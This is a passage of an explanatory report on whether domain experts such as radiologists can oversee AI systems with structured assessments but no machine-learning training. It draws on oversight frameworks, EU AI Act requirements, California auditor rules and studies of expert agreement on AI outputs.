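# Can domain experts oversee AI without machine-learning expertise? The argument and its assumptions

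## The argument and its premises

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. Laws, professional guidelines and evaluation tools often assign this job to experts in the system's field, so a doctor oversees a medical system and a loan officer oversees a credit-scoring system. Most of these experts have never built an AI system. The usual argument is that they do not need that experience if a structured procedure guides them.

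### One overseer and what she has to decide

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a radiologist whose hospital has bought a program that reads CT scans of the head. The program marks regions that look like acute bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage for each scan. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary intervention. The hospital would like the radiologist to sign off the program, although she did not write it and has never seen the scans it was trained on.

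Her signature covers more than one decision. Before the program is used on patients, she has to judge whether it works well enough on the hospital's own patients and scanners. Once it is running, she has to decide whether to accept its finding on each scan. Months later, someone has to notice if its accuracy has slipped and have the authority to switch it off. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), which announces the College's new guideline, calls for sites to test a tool locally before deployment, watch it for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) and define rules for stopping it.

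The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the draft that went to the College's Council, recommended that only licensed physicians use imaging AI tools, and only if they could do the same work unaided and had training in judging the tool's output. These physicians and their practices remained responsible and liable for the patient's care. The draft listed data scientists as a separate role, whose tasks included helping to design statistically sound local tests. A physician may therefore be liable for a tool whose testing she is not equipped to design.

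### The terms

Machine learning is a way of making software in which the computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. This process is called training, and its result is a model. Current general-purpose AI is based on neural networks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting a set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text, and it writes one fragment at a time, each based on the text before it. Nobody sets the weights by hand, so neither the radiologist nor most engineers can tell from them why the model flagged a particular scan.

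A domain expert has recognised knowledge of the field in which an AI system operates, such as medicine or lending, but no training in building such systems. Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how to train, build, modify and debug models. Measurement expertise, which is separate from both and easy to overlook, is knowledge of sampling, error rates, test design and statistics.

Suppose an AI program that detects bleeding on scans catches 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flags 10 per cent of scans without one. In a trauma unit where one scan in ten shows a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In a clinic where one scan in fifty shows a bleed, the same program produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from half to less than a sixth because bleeds are rarer in the clinic. An expert at reading scans may never have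 had reason to do this calculation, and an engineer may not know how common bleeds are in either place. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on performance metrics in imaging AI, therefore recommends that hospitals involve radiologists and clinicians in estimating how common a disease is locally.

Gaube and colleagues offer a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a signature that changes nothing is not effective oversight, even if the person signing is well qualified.

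People can oversee a system in two ways. In output review, they judge answers or decisions one at a time, as the radiologist does when she corrects the program's report on a patient. In system-level evaluation, they judge the system by its behaviour over many cases, groups and periods. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which can halt or override a single output, and systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data and can lead to retraining or redesign. They give a radiologist as an example of a real-time overseer and a system designer as an example of a systemic one.

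A structured assessment is a fixed set of questions, criteria or scoring rules that an assessor applies to an AI system or its outputs. The narrower term "rubric" means a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a single output.

### Why people make the argument

Much of the case rests on responsibility. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that domain experts and compliance officers have legal and ethical duties to evaluate AI but are shut out of the evaluation. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as expecting overseers of high-risk systems to understand what those systems can and cannot do. Clinicians in Northern Ireland, interviewed about AI for lung cancer diagnosis in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, were aware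 that the onus of the final decision fell on them. It is reasonable and fair to give the person who carries the liability the means to inspect the AI, but this does not show that she would inspect it well.

The argument from knowledge of harm is more direct. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a novice who reads an AI system's medical answer may attend to its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it ranks urgency correctly and separates established protocols from contested ones. Insurance provides another example. After Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers, including through their algorithms, the state's insurance division had to work out how to test life-insurance models for racial bias. It first had to define when two applicants count as similar, a task that MIT Sloan Management Review's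 *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, by auditors at the consultancy ORCAA who assisted the state, calls "the domain of life insurance experts, not data scientists". The division eventually proposed comparing applicants by type of policy, size of death benefit, age, gender and tobacco use.

Access is also an issue. Lucas and colleagues point out that widely used evaluation libraries such as DeepEval and Ragas require users to write Python and set up a programming environment. Hosted services avoid some of that work but may send the material being evaluated to an outside company, which is a problem if it contains patient records. Lucas and colleagues instead offer a tool that runs in a web browser.

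The supply of experts probably matters too. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and loan officers surely far outnumber people who train models, and a scheme that needs a machine-learning specialist in every clinic and bank branch will be impractical. But none of the works named here gives a count, and the useful figure would be the number of experts with time for the task, which must be much smaller.

Several of these authors have a stake in the answer. Goldfarb and most of his colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgement; ORCAA is an auditing firm; and Lucas and colleagues are presenting their own software. Their descriptions of the problem may still be accurate, but their confidence that structured expert review solves it needs support from outside evidence.

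### Six premises

The argument seems to have no standard statement. The version below is this report's reconstruction, based on what proponents write and what their conclusions would require.

1. Recognition: domain experts can tell good outputs from bad ones in their field.
2. Correction: they will act on that judgement at work.
3. Visibility: what matters about the system shows in the outputs they review.
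4. Structure: a well-made assessment supplies the knowledge they lack and makes their verdicts consistent.
5. Durability: their advantage lasts as AI improves.
6. Legitimacy: widening oversight in this way makes it more democratic.

Recognition has the most research behind it, but that research supports it only under certain conditions. Goldfarb and colleagues rely on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A radiologist who later finds out which patients were bleeding comes close to meeting these conditions. Expertise does much worse in long-range political prediction, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. Their own first application, which includes judging whether AI answers about the news are neutral, seems to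 meet the conditions poorly, since it is hard to see how a reviewer would ever learn that her verdict on neutrality was wrong.

Correction is a separate premise because a person can see an error and let it through. The radiologist may have forty scans waiting, or a manager who wants every override explained. She may also show automation bias, deferring to the program when her own judgement or the evidence in front of her should have led her to reject its advice. For Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene depends on the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. Expertise supplies at most the understanding. Correction can also fail when an expert overrides advice that was right.

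Visibility concerns the object under review. If the program misses bleeds twice as often in one group of patients as in another, each missed bleed is in principle visible on its own scan, but finding the disparity requires counting the misses in each group. The radiologist could be right about every case she reviews and still not know that the disparity exists.

The premise about structure combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The claim about consistency draws on a long line of work, begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that simple mechanical rules often beat unstructured clinical judgement. The usual test of consistency is inter-rater agreement, the rate at which different assessors reach the same verdict on the same item, ideally corrected for chance. Goldfarb and colleagues infer from Meehl's result that expertise is most reliable when translated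 into explicit procedures. A sceptic could instead take it as a reason to keep the rules and dispense with the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues go partway towards this, since their experts set and calibrate the standards and automated judges then apply them.

The other claim, that an assessment can supply missing knowledge, is harder to support. A form may include a question about whether the test sample was representative, but this only helps a reader who can recognize a representative sample. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, reports that domain experts often struggled with AI concepts when helping to design evaluation criteria, and recommends structured training for them. Designing criteria is harder than applying someone else's, so this finding does not refute the premise. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI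 in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) is more relevant to applying criteria. It describes non-technical public servants as usually ill-suited to translating technical metrics into the terms of their own work, and recommends that developers build interfaces in those terms. If that is right, much of the translation has to happen before the expert opens the form.

On Durability, Goldfarb and colleagues argue that better AI will not remove the need for independent, expert-based evaluation, because a company cannot credibly grade its own product, however good it is. This is a fair argument for independence, but independence depends on who employs the reviewer, and an independent reviewer can still know less than the system under review. Durability as stated here requires experts to keep better judgement than the AI, and the accountability argument does not show that they will.

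Legitimacy is about who ought to have a say. *AISPA* (2026), a paper on auditing the instructions that developers write for chatbots, cites work on participatory auditing, in which third parties help represent users. A radiologist is an outsider to the software company, but she works at the hospital, and her patients did not choose her to speak for them.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The same argument is used to support two different conclusions. The weak one is that domain experts are necessary for good oversight. The strong one is that domain experts with a structured assessment are sufficient, so they can oversee a system without a machine-learning or measurement specialist beside them. Sufficiency here covers finding faults and stopping the system, and leaves repair to engineers. The strong conclusion still relies on technical expertise, because it assumes that specialists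 can put what they know into the assessment once and that domain experts can then reuse it many times.

| Premise | Does the weak conclusion need it? | Does the strong conclusion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes, and others must lack the ability | Yes |
| Correction | No, if someone else acts on the verdict | Yes |
| Visibility | No, others can examine the rest | Yes, unless the assessment reaches beyond outputs |
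| Structure | No | Yes |
| Durability | Only for future systems | Only for future systems |
| Legitimacy | No | Only for the further claim that the oversight is democratic |

The weak conclusion depends on an assumption its supporters rarely state, that even a well-designed automated test could not spot the same errors without expert input. If one could, experts would be useful but no longer necessary. For now, the insurance case suggests that someone has to decide what counts as an error before any test can detect it.

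The strong conclusion is demanding because its premises apply in sequence, and errors can get through at each step. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors, and 80 of them show in outputs the expert reads. If she recognises 80% of those and acts on 75% of the ones she recognises, she stops 48. These figures are invented, but an overseer with these rates would not be incompetent, and more than half of the errors still get through. A structured assessment would have to raise the rates considerably to make her sufficient on her own.

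Most published positions are closer to the weak conclusion. In NIST's *Appendix A*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, domain experts guide design and interpret outputs to support the teams that do the testing. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a large UK teaching hospital where a board of radiologists, image-analysis specialists, IT staff and managers evaluates imaging AI. Goldfarb and colleagues call domain knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" and screen their experts for the ability to assess reasoning under uncertainty. Colorado's draft rule divided the work similarly, using insurance knowledge to decide which factors make applicants similar and a regression analysis to do the test. It called for further investigation if approval rates differed between races by a statistically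 significant margin of more than five percentage points.

Lucas and colleagues come closest to the strong conclusion. They describe a compliance officer with no programming background who audits a hospital's patient-triage assistant without help from its developers, and they present this as what responsible AI governance means in practice. But the officer is an illustrative example, and the reported checks test whether the software computes its scores correctly and consistently. They do not establish whether a real officer would reach the right verdict about the assistant from those scores.

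## What an overseer has to know and be able to do

Whether a domain expert can oversee an AI system without technical help depends on which tasks she is given. Correcting the report on a single scan, noticing that a program has become less accurate over time, and checking that a hospital keeps to the conditions of a device's approval each require different knowledge. An argument that holds for one of these tasks may fail for another, so it helps to separate them before asking who can do them.

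### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight as a third layer, alongside real-time and systemic oversight. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require a model to be retrained. At the systemic layer, overseers may change the system itself, the way people work with it, or the organisation around it.

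The overseer follows the same loop at every layer: she monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. If she finds a problem she cannot fix, she passes it to another layer, as a radiologist would if the program kept making the same mistake. The layers describe roles, so one person may work in several of them.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, and draws on psychology, philosophy and law as well as computing. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, using examples they wrote themselves. The examples show that it can describe oversight in very different fields, but not that oversight arranged this way prevents more harm.

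Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager cannot tell from a low score whether poor audio caused it. Gaube and colleagues therefore give her a tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors. She still has to notice its warnings while reviewing many applications, and to understand that they are a reason to distrust the score. Her experience of judging applicants becomes useful after that, when she watches the interview and makes her own assessment.

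An overseer can intervene only if she is capable of intervening and intervention is feasible. Capability covers authority, relevant skill, willingness to act, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Intervention is feasible if a suitable action exists and its cost, effort and risk are tolerable. The hiring manager has the authority and skill to ignore a score and assess the applicant herself, but if thousands of people apply, she will not have time to do this for all of them.

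How much skill she needs also depends on what the organisation expects oversight to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three goals. The least demanding is handover, in which she takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Error detection requires her to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which she overrides wrong outputs and relies on right ones well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

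### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

The framework builds on an earlier definition of the effective overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
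- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A broken stop button leaves an attentive and well-informed overseer without causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles through hours of uneventful traffic may be unable to stay focused, which is a failure of self-control. A racist overseer of university admissions could override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

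Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. They add that an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. Domain expertise is one of sixteen factors they list that help or hinder an overseer. In their account, it improves epistemic access, since an experienced physician will more often know when a diagnosis is wrong, and it sometimes adds causal power. They do not credit it with improving self-control or intentions. Training for the oversight role could help with all four conditions, so on this account a hospital that appoints an excellent radiologist as an overseer still needs to train her for the role.

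Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the knowledge required varies with the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. We can therefore use the conditions in their definition to identify what a radiologist might lack, but not to determine whether she knows enough.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. This complicates the argument that domain experts should oversee AI because they already carry the responsibility. On this view, a person who signs for a system without the power to change it, or without enough knowledge of it, is not morally responsible for its failures, even if she is legally liable. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants without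 a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These results concern how people felt, so they are better evidence about blame than about how well anyone oversaw the drone.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adapts the four conditions for people who design oversight software. It adds ideas from work psychology, such as letting overseers master the task and see their contribution as meaningful. Designers cannot stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

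Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues define oversight differently, although Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers. The earlier paper treats monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as extra duties that an overseer may have, outside oversight itself. In the later paper, similar work makes up much of the systemic layer. The definition affects the strong conclusion, that a domain expert with a structured assessment is sufficient. The radiologist looks well suited to oversight on the narrower definition, which mostly involves reviewing output, but the wider one would also require her to evaluate the system as a whole. The wider definition is closer to how most people use the word, because a hospital that corrected single reports and never checked the program's overall accuracy would hardly be overseeing it.

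### The haemorrhage program at each layer

In the radiology example, the radiologists who report on the scans oversee the program in real time. A radiologist compares the program's finding with the image, earlier scans and what she knows about the patient. If she disagrees, she can look at the region again, ask for a second opinion or override the finding.

Gaube and colleagues expect the overseer to be expert at reading head CTs and to know what the program is for, where its limits are and how it tends to fail. For instance, it may do badly on scans that were taken after surgery, are blurred by movement or show calcium deposits. She can learn this without learning how to train a model. She essentially needs a list of known weaknesses, which the vendor or the hospital can give her once somebody has tested the program for them.

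Systemic oversight is the job of senior radiologists, CT managers, clinical safety staff and system designers. They meet weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update. They look at how often the program raises alerts, whether overrides cluster in certain kinds of case, how long reports take and what staff have complained about. They can recalibrate or retrain the program, change the order in which radiologists read scans, give staff more training or suspend the program.

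To do this well, overseers at this layer have to tell random variation from bias or drift. In a hospital that sees twenty bleeds a month, a program that misses one bleed in ten on average will miss four or more in about one month out of eight by chance. A committee that did not know this might suspend a program that was working as well as ever, or get used to ignoring bad months and miss a real decline. The skills that Gaube and colleagues list for this layer are clinical risk assessment, audit, incident investigation and an understanding of how AI systems behave, but not statistics. They may regard statistics as part of audit, but a hospital that recruited from the list could easily have nobody who could do the calculation.

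At the compliance layer, regulators, accreditation bodies and compliance officers monitor incident reports, adverse-event alerts and negligence claims. They check the program's use against medical-device regulations and contracts, and they can restrict it, order retraining or withdraw certification. Their expertise is in regulation, audit and safety evaluation. One risk Gaube and colleagues identify is that compliance criteria may not be clinically specific enough. For example, a rule that counts missed bleeds regardless of size or location would treat a trivial miss and a fatal one alike. Clinicians can help write better criteria even if they never enforce them.

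The insulin example shows how much a person can oversee without technical or professional training. The AI system adjusts insulin doses for someone with diabetes, and the real-time overseer is usually the patient, sometimes with help from a parent or school nurse. She compares the system's suggestions with what she has eaten and with symptoms such as shakiness. If she doubts a reading, she can prick her finger and test her blood, which gives her a quick, independent check on the quantity the system controls. She can also switch the automation off. The radiologist can similarly check the AI's output against the image. A loan officer has no such check on a prediction that an applicant will default, because the outcome is known only months or years later, and only if the bank makes the loan. Domain expertise is probably most useful at the real-time layer in fields where the expert can check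 the answer herself.

Even for insulin, the systemic layer includes safety engineers, data scientists and clinicians with advanced technology training. They search many patients' records for recurring errors, such as high glucose after meals, and refine the settings and software.

### Which knowledge each task needs

Gaube and colleagues list skills by role but do not separate measurement expertise from machine-learning expertise. The table below separates the two for six common tasks. Its entries are judgements based on what each task involves, not experimental findings.

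| Task | Domain expertise | Measurement expertise | Machine-learning expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a wrong output | Essential | Seldom needed | Useful for knowing typical failures |
| Noticing drift | Useful for ruling out changes in patients or practice | Essential | Useful for finding the cause |
| Testing for group differences | Essential for deciding which groups and cases to compare | Essential | Seldom needed |
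| Choosing a threshold | Essential for weighing the harms | Essential for estimating error rates | Seldom needed |
| Ordering retraining | Useful for identifying the errors that matter | Essential for showing that the fault is real and that retraining cured it | Essential for choosing retraining over other remedies |
| Stopping use | Essential for judging the harm of going without | Essential if the grounds are statistical | Seldom needed |

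Some tasks need two kinds of knowledge at once. One is choosing the threshold, which is how probable a bleed must be before the haemorrhage program raises an alarm. In the trauma unit with 100 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, the program catches 90 and raises 90 false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 96 bleeds but raise 225 false alarms. The unit would find six more bleeds but have 135 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra bleed. In the clinic, where only 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the same change would catch about one more bleed and add 147 false alarms.

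A radiologist is well placed to judge whether either trade is worth making, because she knows how missed bleeds affect patients and how false alarms affect a busy department. Someone with measurement expertise has to produce the figures. Neither needs to know how the network was trained, but the vendor has to let the hospital change the setting.

A compliance officer can order a vendor to fix a fault without knowing how to fix it, but deciding on retraining, when a new threshold or a narrower range of patients might be enough, requires someone who understands why the model made the error. Stopping the program is technically much simpler. In the radiology example, a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor. She needs to know what the department will do without the program and have the authority to suspend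 it.

In the table, measurement expertise is essential to four of the six tasks and sometimes to a fifth, while machine-learning expertise is essential to one. If the table is roughly right, a domain expert overseeing a finished system would need help from a statistician more often than from an engineer. This supports the strong conclusion in one respect, because hospitals, banks and schools have long used statistics, and a specialist can write a procedure that others follow for routine comparisons.

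But the result depends on the choice of tasks, and all six concern a system already in use. Knowledge of machine learning matters more when testing whether a system will withstand unusual conditions or deliberate attack. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 publications on this kind of audit and surveyed 128 practitioners about what it should cover. They explain that an auditor must start with a precise claim, for example that an image classifier will keep a minimum accuracy when the images contain a stated amount of noise. Passing that test would not show that the classifier stays accurate on blurred images. The auditor must also judge whether the evidence is enough to support the claim.

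For the haemorrhage program, a radiologist could name the conditions that matter, such as patient movement, and someone with measurement expertise could set the required accuracy and the number of scans. Designing attacks on the model, or inspecting its weights and internal calculations, would require a machine-learning specialist. About 81 per cent of the ratings that surveyed practitioners gave the requirements proposed by Owotogbe and colleagues were favourable, but the requirements have not yet been shown to work in real audits.

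The table also counts what tasks require, not what people lack. Doctors usually learn some statistics, and loan officers may work with default rates every day, but few of either will have trained a model. In the opinion article *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara, a data scientist who sits on company boards, describes auditors' skills in machine learning, algorithmic bias, data governance and model transparency as unevenly developed. Auditors who come from accounting already know how to sample records and weigh evidence, so machine learning could well be their larger gap. For domain experts who oversee a system in daily use, the larger gap is still more likely to be measurement, but confirming this would take a survey of working overseers.

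### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

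1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The first three abilities mostly concern epistemic access, and the last two are forms of causal power. None corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues read the article as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, since oversight measures must be able to prevent or reduce risk.

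Domain expertise contributes most to deciding when to override an output, and less to the first and third abilities. When the haemorrhage program reports an 80 per cent probability of a bleed, the radiologist can interpret the figure correctly only if she knows whether about eight in ten scans given that figure show a bleed. She cannot learn this from the scan in front of her. The provider or the hospital has to test it and give her the result in a form she can use. Article 14 is consistent with this, because it makes the provider responsible for enabling the overseer and does not require her to acquire the knowledge alone.

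Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not name a degree, a licence or a body of technical knowledge. A radiologist without machine-learning expertise can therefore qualify, but her medical licence is not enough on its own, because the hospital must also be satisfied that she is competent to oversee this particular system.

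The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement may lapse in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Outside biometric identification, the articles refer to overseers in the plural and do not prevent a hospital from dividing the work. They do not specify whether each overseer needs all five abilities or a team can have them collectively.

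Article 4 covers AI literacy more generally. The version the EU adopted in 2024 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI are sufficiently AI-literate. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on the Commission and the member states to encourage literacy. Even the original version would have done little to determine who is fit to oversee a high-risk system, because it set no standard for that role and also applied to ordinary users.

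The package has been in force since July 2026, and its more important effect for overseers is a delay. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 14. Hospitals and banks have more time to prepare for the same oversight requirements, and courts and regulators will take longer to work out what "necessary competence" means.

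### Qualifications for outside auditors

Since July 2025, an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence required of outside bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Legara presents it as a sign that the auditing profession is formalising its own accountability. The certificates these bodies issue cover an organisation's procedures for managing AI, which are assessed against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital could have excellent procedures and still run a haemorrhage program that performs poorly on its own patients, at least until the procedures revealed the problem.

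California has gone further by regulating who may carry out AI audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises the two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a company to have an audit.

AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a covered audit from 1 January 2029 unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Applicants must list any relevant certifications they hold and supply an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. Mondaq's summary describes detailed rules on independence and reporting. For example, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and their reports must describe the audit's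 limitations. The summary mentions no minimum technical qualification.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). A pre-enactment version of the bill, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, defines an IVO as an auditor that has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Expertise in identifying metrics and methods is close to measurement expertise. The same version allows an auditor to be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, so a single person might qualify.

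In practice the state seems likely to assess the organisation. The software trade association BSA, in a letter about the bill before it passed, noted that the agency would consider whether an applicant "employs personnel with sufficient technical expertise". BSA complained that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications. It had reason to be wary of new audits, but the complaint was fair, because the bill left the agency to decide what counts as sufficient. An executive order of 18 September gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria.

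The same order called for recommendations from the agency and a group of outside experts. These appeared in November and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require AI companies to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or technical expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. These proposals for legislation would mainly affect the developers of powerful models, and would affect a hospital that buys a haemorrhage program only indirectly.

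Expertise can reasonably be asked of an organisation rather than of each member, because hardly anyone could cover everything that evaluating AI can involve. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cites guidelines from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and his colleagues. They warn that evaluating AI properly can take experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and that auditors should examine a company's incentives as well as its technology.

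So the auditing rules mostly require technical competence from an organisation, while the EU's oversight rules require competence from the people assigned to the task, without specifying that it be technical. A large hospital can satisfy both by building a team in which radiologists judge outputs and a data scientist designs the tests, much as in the American College of Radiology's draft guideline. A rural clinic or a small lender may have only one person to assign. She can be competent at her own profession and have full authority to switch the system off, but she will still need to know its error rates, and often the only source will be the company that sold it.

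## How well experts judge AI outputs

An overseer with full authority over an AI system is of little use if she cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones. The recognition premise holds that domain experts can tell the two apart in their own field. This should be easiest in a study that gives experts plenty of time and no AI recommendation. Experts who judge poorly under those conditions are unlikely to do better on a busy hospital ward.

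### Agreement and accuracy

An assessment is reliable if different assessors reach the same verdict, and valid if the verdict is right. Most studies measure reliability, because that takes only a second expert, while measuring validity requires knowing the right answer. Two radiologists who learned from the same textbook could miss the same faint bleeds and agree perfectly. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes the same point about its four AI judges, which could agree and still be wrong.

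Disagreement between experts sets a lower limit on their errors. If every output is either acceptable or not, two experts who give opposite verdicts on 15 of 100 outputs make at least 15 errors between them, because one of them must be wrong each time. They may make many more, because they could both be wrong about some of the other 85.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when most outputs are good. Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose their few rejections at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

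kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two experts judge the same 100 outputs, with these invented results:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First expert rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
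| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 85 of the 100 outputs. If one had accepted 88 per cent at random and the other 87 per cent, both would have accepted 76.56 per cent of outputs (0.88 × 0.87) and both would have rejected 1.56 per cent (0.12 × 0.13). Chance agreement is therefore 78.12 per cent, and kappa is about 0.31.

The two experts both rejected only 5 of the 20 outputs that at least one of them rejected. This matters more for oversight than the 85 per cent, because an overseer's job is to stop bad outputs. Working alone, the first expert would have stopped 12 outputs, 7 of which her colleague would have let through. The table does not show which of them was right. If all 20 outputs were bad, each expert missed at least a third of them. If only the 5 that both rejected were bad, both experts caught every bad output but also raised some false alarms.

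Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs. If the same two experts had agreed on 43 acceptances and 42 rejections, their agreement would still be 85 per cent but kappa would be about 0.70. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), legal experts labelled answers from AI legal research tools as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. Their agreement was 85.4 per cent, almost the same as in the invented example, but kappa was 0.77. Those two figures imply chance agreement of only about 37 per cent, so the labels must have been more evenly spread.

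In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), by contrast, physicians found most of the answers from two small models incorrect, so their raw agreement about those models was high but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was lower. A low kappa can therefore result from a sample in which most answers get the same rating, as well as from poor judgement, and it is hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

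### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores AI answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. To check the scoring, physicians judged whether individual answers met individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each case was one answer in a conversation, judged against one criterion, and nearly every case had exactly two verdicts. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. The rate was 25.8 per cent for criteria about emergency referrals, where a mistake could be especially harmful.

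If each criterion has a right answer, the physicians were wrong at least 11 per cent of the time on average. They judged the criterion met in 77 per cent of their verdicts, so they would often have agreed by chance. Assuming that all the physicians were equally lenient, a rough calculation from these figures gives a kappa a little under 0.4. It also suggests that when at least one of two physicians judged a criterion unmet, both did only about a third of the time, which is not much better than the invented pair of experts.

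Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few careless or unusually harsh physicians had caused the disagreement. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. The criterion explained another 15.8 per cent, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. A hospital therefore could not expect much improvement from replacing its strictest and most lenient assessors.

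Physicians also did not appear to agree more often when they judged cases in their own specialty. This is weak evidence, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases she was given, so they could have missed a real benefit from specialist knowledge.

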